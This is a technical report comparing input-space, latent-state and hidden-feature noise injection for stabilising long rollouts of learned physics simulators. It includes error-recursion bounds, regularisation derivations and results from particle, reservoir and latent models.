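# Noise injection for stabilising learned simulators: input-space and latent-space noise compared

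## Learned simulators, their compounding errors, and where noise can be added

A learned simulator is a trained model that predicts the next state of a system, such as water in a tank, the atmosphere, a robot arm or the picture on a game screen, from its recent states. Conventional simulators compute these states from equations, which is often slow, and a good one can take years to build. A learned simulator learns the behaviour from recorded examples and can run far faster. To predict more than one step ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next input. Each prediction is slightly wrong, so the next one starts from an inaccurate state, and after hundreds of steps the result may no longer resemble anything the real system would do.

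Noise injection is a common remedy for compounding errors, and it adds little computation. During training, engineers add small random disturbances to the states that the model receives, so that it learns to make sensible predictions from slightly wrong inputs. They can add the noise to measured quantities, such as positions, velocities or pixels, or to a compressed representation that the model has learned. People easily confuse the two, and the choice between them depends on what the model passes from one step to the next.

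### A tank of water made of particles

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, represented water, sand and a viscous "goop" as thousands of particles. For each particle their model receives a position, the last five velocities and a label for the material. One step then goes like this:

1. An encoder turns each particle into a list of 128 numbers and links it to every particle within a fixed radius.
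2. In ten rounds of "message passing", a network updates each particle's list from the lists of its neighbours.
3. A decoder turns the final lists into one acceleration per particle.
4. Ordinary arithmetic adds the acceleration to the velocity, and the new velocity to the position.

The new positions and velocities become part of the simulator's next input. Repeating this prediction step is called a rollout.

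Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained their model without rollouts. It learned to predict each time step in a conventional simulator's recordings from the one before. Apart from the added noise, this is one-step training, in which the model predicts the next state from true states, never from its own predictions. One-step training is convenient. In the simplest case, given by Venkatraman (2017), a linear model multiplies the state by a matrix A. Fitting A to single steps has a closed-form solution. Fitting it to a whole rollout means fitting powers of A, which is not a convex problem, so an optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution.

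A learned simulator can have a small one-step error and still have a large rollout error. The one-step error is the error after a single prediction from a true state, while the rollout error is measured over many predictions, each fed back as input for the next. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues ran a three-dimensional water test with about 13,000 particles and 800 steps in a container roughly 1 unit wide. The mean squared one-step error was 8.66 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0001 in each coordinate. Over the rollout, the mean squared error was 0.0101, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, or a tenth of the container's width. This was about a thousand times the typical one-step error, even though the model was trained with noise.

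Splashing water is chaotic, so some of that growth would occur with any simulator. The model causes the rest, much of it through distribution shift, the difference between the true states in the training data and the imperfect states in a rollout. A predicted state may have two particles slightly too close together, or a surface rougher than real water would have. One-step training doesn't teach the model how to handle such inputs, so its next error tends to be larger, which moves the following state even further from the training data. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) describes the same feedback for time-series models in general. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls distribution shift "data shift", and researchers on language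 models call it "exposure bias".

### The error recursion

A short calculation shows how quickly errors can build up. Write x(n) for the true state after n steps, x̂(n) for the predicted one, f for the model and e(n) for the distance between x̂(n) and x(n). Two numbers describe the model:

- ε is the largest one-step error, the furthest that f(x(n)) can land from x(n+1).
- L bounds how much the model stretches differences between inputs. For any two inputs a and b, the outputs f(a) and f(b) lie at most L times as far apart as a and b. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.

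The prediction x̂(n+1) is f(x̂(n)). Now take f(x(n)), the prediction the model would have made from the true state, as a stopover on the way from the prediction to the truth. The direct distance cannot exceed the distance by way of the stopover, so

e(n+1) ≤ |f(x̂(n)) − f(x(n))| + |f(x(n)) − x(n+1)| ≤ L·e(n) + ε

The first term is the old error, stretched by at most L. The second is fresh error. Starting from a perfect initial state and applying the rule n times gives

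e(n) ≤ ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

Venkatraman proves the corresponding theorem: the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps if L is above 1, and in proportion to the number of steps if L equals 1. With L below 1 the sum levels off at ε/(1 − L). For ε = 0.01 the bounds are:

| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 26 |

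After ten steps the three columns are nearly the same, but after a hundred the last is 130 times the first. A short test can therefore miss a difference that becomes large in a long rollout. Halving ε halves every entry, while lowering L from 1.05 to 1 divides the hundred-step bound by 26. Noise helps largely by lowering L, so it can improve a long rollout even when it makes single steps slightly less accurate.

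In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model to a toy slot car circling a track, using a standard method that fits only single-step predictions. The largest eigenvalue of the fitted matrix, which sets the long-run growth of errors in a linear model, was 1.0122. Growth at that rate multiplies an error by about 38 over 300 steps. After further training on the model's own mistakes, the eigenvalue was 0.9986. Over 50 steps, the original and retrained models had almost the same error, 0.0125 and 0.0120 on a scale where the whole track is 1. Over 300 steps, the error was 0.54 for the original model and 0.029 for the retrained one.

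### How far to trust the bound

The recursion gives an upper bound, not a forecast. L and ε are worst cases over all states and directions, but a real rollout mostly meets milder ones, and errors in different directions partly cancel. A bound of 26 is also meaningless for particles in a container 1 unit wide, since nothing can miss by more than the size of the container. Still, Venkatraman shows that a model with a single variable and a slope above 1 attains the exponential rate, because every later step multiplies an early mistake by the slope.

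An engineer who estimates L from true states alone may also get a number that is too low, because of distribution shift. L has to hold between true states and the wrong states that a rollout produces, and the training data contain little information about how steep the model is around those wrong states.

A small L is not a goal in itself either. A model with L below 1 pulls all starting points together, so after a long run its state no longer depends on where it started. Venkatraman calls the resulting behaviour "boring". For example, a learned video of a fireplace settles into its average picture. Chaotic systems drive nearby states apart, so a faithful model of one must do the same at about the right rate.

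Biswas (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models*, measured fresh error and amplification separately for five kinds of network. The test systems included the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves in one dimension, and a stirred two-dimensional flow. Biswas used the relative one-step error from true states as a proxy for ε, and the spectral radius of the Jacobian (the size of the largest eigenvalue of the model's local linear approximation) as a proxy for L. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a median radius below 1, so it damped disturbances. It still had the worst rollouts on the flow, with a mean squared error of 0.323 against 0.136 for the two best models, because it made large fresh errors at every step. On the wave equation, a plain feed-forward network with a radius above 1 matched the best models early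 in the rollout, at 0.054 each, but finished at 0.445 against their 0.194. Biswas concludes that fresh error and amplification jointly govern long rollouts, and these two failures support that conclusion.

A growing error curve is therefore weak evidence of a bad model. *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (Parthipan, Anand and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting only the error that better modelling could remove. It compares the rollout with a second model that predicts the target time directly from the initial conditions, without feeding any output back in. Chaos and unobserved variables limit both models alike, so any error beyond the reference's comes from the rollout itself. The weakness of this method is that the reference is also a trained model. In one of the paper's examples, a deliberately crude reference made the rollout look bad at short range, even though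 the rollout was better than the reference there.

### What a model carries from step to step

Unlike the particle simulator, Biswas's wave and flow models make their predictions in a compressed latent space, which determines where noise can be added. An encoder first compresses the measured variables into a latent state, a shorter learned representation of the system's state. For the flow, it reduces a grid of 4,096 values to 256, and for the waves, 128 values to 32. During the rollout, the model repeatedly predicts the next latent state from the current one. A decoder converts latent states back into measured variables only when somebody wants to look at the result.

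The particle simulator has an encoder and a decoder as well, and its 128-number lists also go by the name "latent". But it discards them at the end of every step and builds new ones from the updated positions and velocities. With E for the encoder, P for the predicting network and D for the decoder, and leaving out the arithmetic that turns accelerations into positions, the two designs are:

- decoding and re-encoding at every step: x(n+1) = D(P(E(x(n))))
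- staying in latent space: z(0) = E(x(0)), then z(n+1) = P(z(n)), with x(n) = D(z(n)) for viewing

The error recursion applies to both designs, but in different units. In the first, e(n) is a distance between physical states, and L belongs to the whole chain of encoder, network and decoder. In the second, e(n) is a distance between latent states, and L belongs to P alone. The decoder still adds some error to the picture, but this error doesn't accumulate because the picture is never fed back into the model. A latent distance of 0.01 also has no fixed physical meaning. Biswas rescales every latent component to the same spread before training. Without a step like this, a noise strength from one latent model is no guide to the right strength for another.

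### Three places for noise

Input-space noise perturbs the measured variables, such as positions, velocities, field values or pixels. In a simulator that decodes and re-encodes, these variables carry errors forward, so the noise roughly imitates the errors of a rollout.

Latent-state noise is noise added to a latent state that the model feeds back to itself. It serves the same purpose for models that stay in latent space. An engineer could instead add noise to the pixels before the model encodes them, but this disturbs the latent state only in directions that pixel changes can produce through the encoder, and the errors of P may lie in other directions.

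Hidden-feature noise is added to a network's internal features, such as the 128-number lists in the particle simulator. The network recomputes these features at each step and does not pass them to the next, so they do not carry error between steps. Noise there may make a network less brittle in general, but it does not imitate rollout error.

Adding any noise to a fed-back state also requires a decision about the training target. Suppose a particle at 0.500 moves to 0.510 in one step, and the noise shifts the input to 0.502. If the target remains a movement of 0.010, the model learns to land at 0.512 and keep the error. Target correction changes the target to 0.008, so the model learns to land at 0.510 and remove the error.

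A video world model predicts the next frame of a scene or game from context frames, which are past frames or their latent states, and feeds each prediction back as context for the next. Noise added to the context frames is input-space noise if they are pixels and latent-state noise if they are latent states.

In papers on latent models, "input noise" often means noise added to the latent state, because the latent state is the input to the predicting network. Notation can also hide the difference. Biswas uses one symbol for the state throughout, but it stands for angles and velocities in a double-pendulum experiment and for latent vectors in the other two experiments. The safe way to tell the two kinds of noise apart is to check which quantity the noise was added to and whether the rollout feeds that quantity back.

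### Early versions of the idea

Noise was already used during training to stabilise echo state networks, which date from 2001. These networks have a large set of random, fixed recurrent connections, and training adjusts only the output weights. If a trained network is unstable, Jaeger (2002), in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, recommends retraining it with small random noise added to the network's update, typically between 0.0001 and 0.01 in size. Later work calls this state noise. The noisy activations carry over from one step to the next, so state noise is closer to latent-state noise than to the other two kinds, although no encoder has learned the representation.

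*Optimization and Applications of Echo State Networks with Leaky Integrator Neurons*, by Jaeger, Lukoševičius and colleagues, also showed how badly training error can mislead. They trained small networks to trace a slow figure eight, then tested them by letting them run freely for 19,000 steps with slight disturbances. They had previously been misled by trajectories that looked perfect for thousands of steps. Without precautions, the average training error was only 0.00046 in normalised units, yet all 20 networks failed. They then added noise to one of the two fed-back coordinates while fitting the weights for the other, which this report calls input-space noise. The training error rose to 0.15, and 13 of the 20 networks were stable. A penalty on large weights stabilised 8, and those traced the figure more accurately. Twenty networks with little tuning are not enough evidence to rank the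 two methods, but adding noise clearly increased both training error and stability.

Data as Demonstrator, introduced by Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell in 2015, uses the model's actual mistakes instead of random disturbances. It trains a one-step model, rolls it out along the training trajectories, pairs each wrong prediction with the true next state from the recorded trajectory, adds these pairs to the data and trains again. The true next state has to come from the recording because it often can't be measured by starting the real system from the predicted state. For example, a predicted pendulum may be off the circle on which its string holds it, where no real pendulum can start. With one type of learner, the method cut multi-step error by 45% for a pendulum and 43% for a simulated helicopter. With random forests, it cut the helicopter's error by only 0.3%, so the benefit depends on the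 learner. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) still cites the method as an answer to errors in multi-step prediction. In unrolled training, a closely related method, the model runs for several steps on its own predictions before or while the loss is computed.

In 2020, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues returned to random noise, adding it to the particles' velocities and correcting the target to match. Of the design choices they varied, they identified the number of message-passing steps and the noise as the main determinants of long-term performance.

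## What training with noise does to a learned model

Adding noise to a model's inputs pairs each target with many nearby inputs instead of one. A model that reacts strongly to small input changes misses the target for many of those inputs, so training favours models that react less. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives a formula for this effect, which connects the noise to L in the error recursion.

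### A penalty on sensitivity

Take a model f with one input and one output. The true state is x, the true next state is y, and the noise ξ is a random number with mean zero and variance σ². The target y stays clean. Training minimises the average of (f(x + ξ) − y)², and for small noise the average works out as follows:

1. A Taylor expansion gives f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·f′(x) + ½ξ²·f″(x), where f′ is the slope of the model and f″ its curvature.
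2. Subtracting y, squaring and dropping every power above ξ² leaves (f(x) − y)² + 2ξ·(f(x) − y)·f′(x) + ξ²·[f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)·f″(x)].
3. On average ξ is zero and ξ² is σ², so the noisy loss is

(f(x) − y)² + σ²·f′(x)² + σ²·(f(x) − y)·f″(x)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises steep slopes, and it grows with the variance of the noise. The third can have either sign, but Bishop shows that it is negligible at the minimum of the noisy loss when the noise is small. At that minimum, f(x) differs from the average target at x only by an amount of order σ². The third term multiplies this difference by another σ², so it is of order σ⁴.

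With several inputs and outputs, f′(x)² becomes the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) explains that, for a one-step simulator, the Jacobian also governs how errors propagate in a rollout. Noise therefore tends to lower L, although the penalty is an average around the training states and L is a worst case. The penalty also pulls every slope towards zero, including slopes that the real system has, and this causes much of the harm that noise can do.

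The noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. If its covariance matrix is Σ, the penalty becomes the trace of J·Σ·Jᵀ, where J is the Jacobian. This penalty suppresses sensitivity most in the noisiest directions. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives a penalty of this kind for a speech decoder trained with realistic recording artifacts.

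The target determines which slope the penalty acts on. Many simulators predict a change g(x) and add it to the state, so the whole step is f(x) = x + g(x), with slope 1 + g′(x). Without target correction, the penalty acts on g′, so training moves the slope of the whole step towards 1, where errors neither grow nor shrink. With target correction, the penalty acts on 1 + g′, so training moves that slope towards 0 and errors shrink.

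### Where the equivalence breaks down

The expansion holds only if the noise is small compared with the distance over which the model's slope changes. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, avoid the expansion by treating Gaussian noise as heat-kernel smoothing, which blurs a function the way diffusing heat blurs a temperature profile. They show that the accuracy of the Taylor approximation depends on the network's overall smoothness. For example, averaging sin(kx) over the noise multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2), while the second-order expansion gives 1 − k²σ²/2. Both factors are 0.995 at kσ = 0.1, but at kσ = 2 the true factor is 0.135 and the expansion gives −1, which has the wrong sign.

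The equivalence can also fail because the model doesn't fit the data. Take f(x) = x² at x = 0, with a target of 1. The noisy loss averages 1 − 2σ² + 3σ⁴, so a little noise lowers it. The slope at that point is zero, and the whole effect comes from the third term, which rewards curvature towards the target. (The example also exposes a slip. Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the third term, which would give 1 − σ² here, and Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, repeat it. Neither conclusion suffers, because both drop the term.)

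It is doubtful that second derivatives can be safely ignored in large networks. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, studied a closely related approximation for noise on a network's weights. They trained image classifiers with two activation functions, the smooth GELU and the piecewise linear ReLU, and both reached 76.8% on ImageNet. Adding a penalty on the gradient of the loss improved the GELU network and harmed the ReLU one, and the researchers traced the difference to the second-derivative term that theorists usually drop. They didn't test input noise, so the evidence is indirect, but it is a reason not to assume that a first-derivative penalty will have the same effect as real noise in a deep network.

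An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, likewise describes the penalty terms from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of standard regularization. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalization on both a regression and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only on the classification problem. Weak output noise only adds a constant to the loss, so jittering a simulator's targets at random won't stabilise it. This result doesn't apply to target correction, because target correction changes the target according to the noise added to the input.

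### The cost in a linear system

In a linear system the expansion is exact, and one can calculate the damage as well as the benefit. Suppose a single state variable follows x(n+1) = a·x(n), and the model is a single weight w. The states in the training data have mean zero and variance s². With noise of variance σ² on the input and the true next state as the target, the average loss is

(w − a)²·s² + w²·σ²

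The first term is smallest at w = a and the second at w = 0. The sum is smallest at

w = a·s²/(s² + σ²)

So the fitted weight is always too small. The table shows the case where the true weight is 1, so the real system keeps its amplitude forever. The last two rows describe a direction in which the training data don't vary and the weight happened to start at 1.2.

| Spread of the data, s | Noise, σ | Fitted weight | Amplitude after 100 steps |
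|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | about 80 million times the start |
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the weight is wrong by only 1%. That error would barely show in a one-step test, but a 100-step rollout loses almost two thirds of its amplitude. For small noise, the fraction remaining after n steps is about exp(−nσ²/s²), so keeping 90% of the amplitude over 800 steps requires noise below about 1.1% of the data's spread.

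The ratio of noise to spread matters separately in each direction. Noise of 0.01 is harmless to a motion with spread 1 but removes most of a motion with spread 0.1 within 100 steps. In a fluid, the small eddies and ripples usually carry the least energy, so equal noise on every variable tends to damp them first.

### Directions without data

The bottom rows of the table show why noise can stabilise a simulator that would otherwise diverge. If the training data has no component in some direction, the loss doesn't depend on the weight for that direction, so gradient descent leaves the weight at its random initial value. If that value is 1.2, any error in that direction grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, and an error of 10⁻⁸ reaches about 0.8 after 100 steps. Noise adds inputs in the missing direction without changing the target, so the best weight becomes zero.

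In *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators*, Floryan (2024) analysed this mechanism for linear systems with any number of variables. Directions missing from the data are common in physics. A system with friction or viscosity quickly settles into a limited set of states, so recordings of it contain little or nothing outside that set. The data don't cover the missing directions because the real system is stable in them, and this lack of data may leave the learned model unstable there.

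The harm from the leftover weights depends on their initial values. Floryan considers the widely used Glorot scheme for random initial weights. For a state with n variables and data in only r directions, the eigenvalues in the missing directions spread evenly over a disk of radius √((n − r)/n) as n grows. That radius is below 1, so a very large system would be stable on average, but in a finite system some eigenvalues can land outside the unit circle, where errors grow. If the network instead predicts a rate of change, any eigenvalue with a positive real part causes instability, and each initial eigenvalue has a 50% chance of having one.

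Floryan's noise affects both the inputs and the recorded next states, as measurement noise would. The noise on the next states averages out, leaving the same shrinkage as in the single-weight example. In each direction that contains data, the learned model keeps a fraction σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + mσ²) of the true dynamics, where m is the number of training pairs and σᵢ²/m is the mean squared size of the data in that direction. In directions without data, the learned dynamics go to zero.

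Weights in missing directions can take a long time to shrink. Under gradient descent, they decay at a rate of σ²/n, while the weight in a direction with data variance s² converges at a rate of s²/n. At s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the decay is ten thousand times slower. Reducing a weight from its initial value of 1.2 to 1 takes about 1,800 times the characteristic learning time of the main direction, compared with 18 times at σ = 0.1. An engineer who stops training when the one-step loss levels off may stop before weak noise has reduced these weights sufficiently. Optimisers that rescale each weight's updates could change these ratios, but Floryan's analysis covers only plain gradient descent.

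A shorter time step Δt makes the damping worse. Each step removes a fraction of roughly σ²/s² of the amplitude, however little time it covers, so halving the time step doubles the loss per second of simulated time. Floryan finds the corresponding effect in models that predict a rate of change, where noise adds an error proportional to 1/Δt to the learned rate. An engineer who copies a noise strength from a model with longer steps will therefore get more damping than expected.

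These formulas hold for linear systems, and Floryan extends them to nonlinear ones by analogy. *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (2026) provides a nonlinear check, using an emulator of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, trained on data with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% noise. At the system's three equilibria and one other state, the eigenvalues of the emulator's Jacobian stayed close to the exact ones under low to moderate noise. The linear formula would predict this, since noise at 10% of the data's spread changes a weight by only 1%. An error of that size can still ruin a long rollout, even if it looks acceptable in a table of eigenvalues.

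### Putting the noise only where it helps

Floryan suggests avoiding the trade-off between stability and bias by adding noise only in the directions without data. Ordinary noise already lies mostly in those directions. If the data lie on a three-dimensional surface among 64 variables, independent noise of equal strength in every variable has on average only 3/64 of its squared length along the surface. The bias remains because damping along the surface depends on the noise strength in those three directions, which adding more variables doesn't reduce.

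Jacobsen and colleagues did the reverse and kept only the noise along the surface. They show that the penalty then acts only on the model's sensitivity in those directions. They wanted to improve regression on curved shapes such as spheroids and a rolled-up sheet, where off-surface inputs never occur. A simulator produces such inputs during a rollout, so noise restricted to the surface would not penalise its sensitivity in the off-surface directions, which are the most dangerous.

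Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Score Manifold*, come closer to Floryan's suggestion. Their model learns a velocity that moves a video frame, a physical field or a molecule along a path through the data. During training, they push the state sideways off the path and correct the target so that the displacement shrinks at a chosen rate λ, which should leave a fraction exp(−λh) of it after a time h. They prove that if the learned sideways velocity is wrong by at most ε, the state's distance from the path settles to at most ε/λ, as long as the state stays near the path. This bound is the continuous-time counterpart of the limit ε/(1 − L) in the error recursion.

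However, noise that moves a state sideways off one trajectory may move it along another. When two recorded trajectories pass close to each other, the same disturbed state can therefore have two different targets. Tauberschmidt and colleagues add a latent variable that identifies the trajectory, and warn that without it the correction may pull a state towards the wrong one. The problem should be greatest for chaotic systems, in which neighbouring trajectories are supposed to separate.

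### Reservoir computers with and without noise

Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, tested both the noise and a penalty derived from it. They used reservoir computers, which work like the echo state networks described earlier, with the fixed random network as the "reservoir", to predict solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation at 64 grid points. They kept the reservoir small, at 500 nodes, to make stability hard to achieve.

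They added noise to the grid values at each training step and kept the true next state as the target. For every method with noise or a penalty, they chose the strengths that gave the most stable runs and, among those, the longest accurate forecasts. Each run lasted 16,000 steps, or 192 Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is the time in which small errors in the true system grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. To judge stability, they compared each predicted step with the step that the true equation would take from the same state, so that divergence caused by chaos would not count against the model. The valid time in the table is how long a forecast's error stayed within 20% of the average distance between true states.

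| Training method | Stable runs out of 1,000 | Median valid time, in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| No noise or penalty | 0 | 0.05 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on large weights | 565 | 0.71 |
| Jacobian and weight penalties | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Noise and weight penalty | 1,000 | 4.24 |
| LMNT and weight penalty | 1,000 | 4.27 |

The best noise had a standard deviation 0.0002 times that of the data. By the linear formula, noise this weak would reduce the amplitude of a normal-sized motion by about 0.06% over 16,000 steps. It could still dominate the fine ripples, which the equation damps so strongly that they are almost absent from the data. This is only a plausible reading of the result, because a reservoir is not linear in its inputs, but it would explain how such weak noise could raise the number of stable runs from 0 to 1,000. With noise, the weight penalty could also be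 about 300 million times weaker than when it was used alone.

Wikner and colleagues derived the deterministic penalty, Linearized Multi-Noise Training (LMNT), by imagining training on infinitely many copies of the recording, each with different noise. The average squared error then splits into the error of the average output and the variance of the output between copies. For small noise, the first term is close to the ordinary loss. To approximate the second, they summed the squared sensitivities of the current output to each of the last K inputs and multiplied by the noise variance.

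For K = 1 this is the ordinary Jacobian penalty, as in Bishop's formula. But a reservoir has memory, so a disturbance can still affect the output several steps later. The median valid time was 2.88 Lyapunov times at K = 1, 3.92 at K = 2, 4.04 at K = 3 and 4.27 at K = 4, with no further gain at K = 5. At K = 4 the penalty matched real noise to within the uncertainty of 0.04. This is good evidence that noise stabilised these models through their sensitivity to past inputs, and that the randomness itself contributed little. It is weaker evidence about deep networks, where training also changes the internal layers and the second-derivative term may matter.

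The penalty also takes less computation to tune. Trying a new noise strength requires running the reservoir through the training data again, whereas trying a new penalty strength only requires rescaling an existing matrix. Computing that matrix from 20 training samples instead of nearly 20,000 gave almost the same valid time, 4.26. Fast tuning is useful because the best forecasts came from strengths just above those at which some runs became unstable, which matters for any sweep of noise strengths too.

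### Translating noise between spaces

The results so far concern noise on measured variables. Comparing it with noise on a latent state requires translating between the two spaces. A decoder with Jacobian J turns a small latent disturbance δz into a physical disturbance of about J·δz. To first order, latent noise with covariance Σ therefore becomes physical noise with covariance J·Σ·Jᵀ.

Suppose a latent state has two coordinates, and the decoder multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. Latent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both coordinates then becomes physical noise of 0.1 in the first variable and 0.001 in the second. Physical noise of 0.01 in both would require latent noise of 0.001 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second.

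The difference also affects the dynamics. If both physical variables have a spread of 1, the latent coordinates have spreads of 0.1 and 10. By the linear formula, latent noise of 0.01 on both coordinates leaves the first with 37% of its amplitude after 100 steps and the second with 99.99%. Rescaling every latent coordinate to the same spread, as Biswas did, equalises the damping.

Real decoders also mix coordinates. A single latent number may set the height of a wave across a whole grid, so noise on it moves all the grid values together in a smooth pattern. Independent noise on the grid values looks like speckle, and changing its strength can't reproduce that pattern. If the decoder is nonlinear, its Jacobian J changes from state to state, so latent noise of constant strength becomes physical noise that varies over the rollout. To measure these effects without computing J, one can perturb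 some latent states, decode them, and compare the results with the decoded originals.

Conversely, an encoder with Jacobian K turns input-space noise with covariance Σ into latent noise with covariance K·Σ·Kᵀ. The encoder may remove most of the noise. Biswas's flow encoder reduces 4,096 values to 256, so at any state there are at least 3,840 independent directions in which a small change to the input leaves the latent state the same to first order. An encoder that averages 100 pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a tenth. An encoder may also amplify noise. One that inverts the two-coordinate decoder above has gains of 0.1 and 10, so physical noise of 0.01 in each coordinate becomes latent noise of 0.001 and 0.1.

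If the encoder and the predicting network P train together on noisy inputs, the penalty acts on the sensitivity of the whole chain from input to output. Training can lower that sensitivity by making the encoder ignore the noise. This helps a simulator that decodes and re-encodes at every step, because errors pass through the encoder each time. A simulator that stays in latent space uses its encoder only at the start, and P may remain as sensitive to its input as before, leaving the rollout just as unstable.

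Latent-state noise acts on P directly. The derivation is the same with z in place of x, and gives a penalty on the Jacobian of P. *Stable by Construction* (Liao, Guilleminot and Tarokh, 2026) builds this effect into its analysis of rollout errors in latent models. But if the encoder is still training, it can weaken the noise by enlarging the latent state. Making every latent value ten times larger makes noise of a fixed size ten times smaller relative to the latent state, without making P any less sensitive. A latent noise strength therefore has a definite meaning only if the scale of the latent state is held fixed.

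## Adding noise to the physical state in particle and mesh simulators

Noise on positions and velocities has a fixed physical meaning, unlike noise on a latent state, whose scale can drift during training. But a particle simulator usually computes velocity as the difference between two successive positions, so perturbing one means changing the other, and a single predicted acceleration can't correct both. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues developed a procedure for handling this in 2020, and later simulators of cloth, airflow and collapsing dams reuse it.

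### The procedure for particles

1. Take six successive true positions of each particle and subtract neighbouring ones to get five velocities. The time step counts as 1, so a velocity is the distance moved in one step.
2. For every particle, coordinate and velocity, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0003. (The containers are about 1 unit wide.)
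3. Add up the draws over time, so that the noise on each velocity is the noise on the previous velocity plus a new draw. This makes the noise a random walk.
4. Shift the positions so that every noisy velocity is still the difference between two noisy positions.
5. Compute the true acceleration from the clean positions and subtract the noise on the latest velocity. The result is the training target.
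6. Train the network to predict this one acceleration, using the squared error as the loss. Rescale inputs and targets to zero mean and unit variance, with statistics collected after the noise is in place.
7. At regular intervals, run full-length rollouts on five validation trajectories, and keep the weights with the lowest rollout error.

Here is an example for one coordinate of one particle, in units of 0.0001. The oldest of the six positions stays where it was.

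| | Oldest velocity | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Latest velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw | 2 | −4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Noise on the velocity | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Shift of the position reached | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The target is the true acceleration minus 0.0005. Adding it to the noisy latest velocity gives the true next velocity. The next position is still wrong by 0.0008, because the noise shifted the particle's starting position.

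Noise makes one-step predictions less accurate, so an engineer who skips the last step of the procedure and selects weights or settings by one-step error will tend to choose too little noise.

The figure of 0.0003 is the standard deviation of each draw, and five draws add up to a standard deviation of √5 × 0.0003, or 0.00067, on the latest velocity. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, give a noise scale of 0.00067 for a model trained on one of the 2020 datasets, in which water pours over ramps. The two numbers probably describe the same noise at different points of the random walk, although neither paper states this. Using 0.00067 as the standard deviation of each draw would make the noise more than twice as strong as intended.

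### Which details of the noise matter

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues varied the noise on goop, their viscous material. They compared four ways of spreading it over the five velocities, always with the same variance on the latest one:

- noise on the latest velocity only
- correlated noise, with one draw shared by all five velocities
- uncorrelated noise, with a separate draw for each velocity
- random-walk noise, as in the procedure above

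The random walk gave the best rollouts. It was chosen to imitate how errors accumulate, and the alternatives seem less realistic. If only the latest velocity is noisy, the network can estimate its true value from the four clean ones. In a rollout this stops working after five steps, when every velocity in the input comes from the model's own predictions. Uncorrelated noise makes the velocities jump back and forth, so the network can average much of it away. Correlated noise gives all five velocities the same error, whereas rollout errors usually change from step to step.

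Rollouts were most accurate at an intermediate noise strength, while one-step accuracy fell as the noise grew. With the default settings, the typical one-step error on goop was about 0.00005 in each coordinate, and the typical rollout error was 0.043. Each draw of noise was about six times as large as the one-step error, and the noise on the latest velocity was about twelve times as large, so the noise resembles the error after many steps.

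Recomputing the links between particles after adding noise made no difference. Noise moves some pairs of particles across the linking radius, but most links survive because draws of 0.0003 shift the latest position by only about 0.0022, or 15% of the 0.015 radius used for goop. The test would be worth repeating with much stronger noise or a smaller radius.

These comparisons all use one material, which flows slowly and settles, so the ranking of the four noise types may not hold for splashing water.

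### Target correction

Target correction is simplest in a first-order system, where the network predicts a change and the simulator adds it to the state once. If the true state goes from 2.0 to 2.3 and noise shifts the input to 2.1, the corrected target is a change of 0.2, which leads to 2.3. The uncorrected change of 0.3 leads to 2.4, so a model trained on it learns to keep the error instead of undoing it.

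Many simulators use target correction without mentioning it. If the loss compares the predicted next state with the true next state, the correction happens automatically, because the model has to reach the true next state from a noisy starting state. An explicit subtraction is needed only if the loss compares changes or accelerations. One therefore has to check what a simulator's loss compares to find out whether it corrects its targets.

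Subtracting the noise from the target after rescaling can give the wrong correction. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 1, the changes per step have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the engineer rescales both to unit variance. Noise of 0.001 on the state is still 0.001 after rescaling, but the matching correction to the rescaled target is 0.1. Subtracting 0.001 instead would remove only 1% of the error. Correcting the target in physical units before rescaling it avoids this problem.

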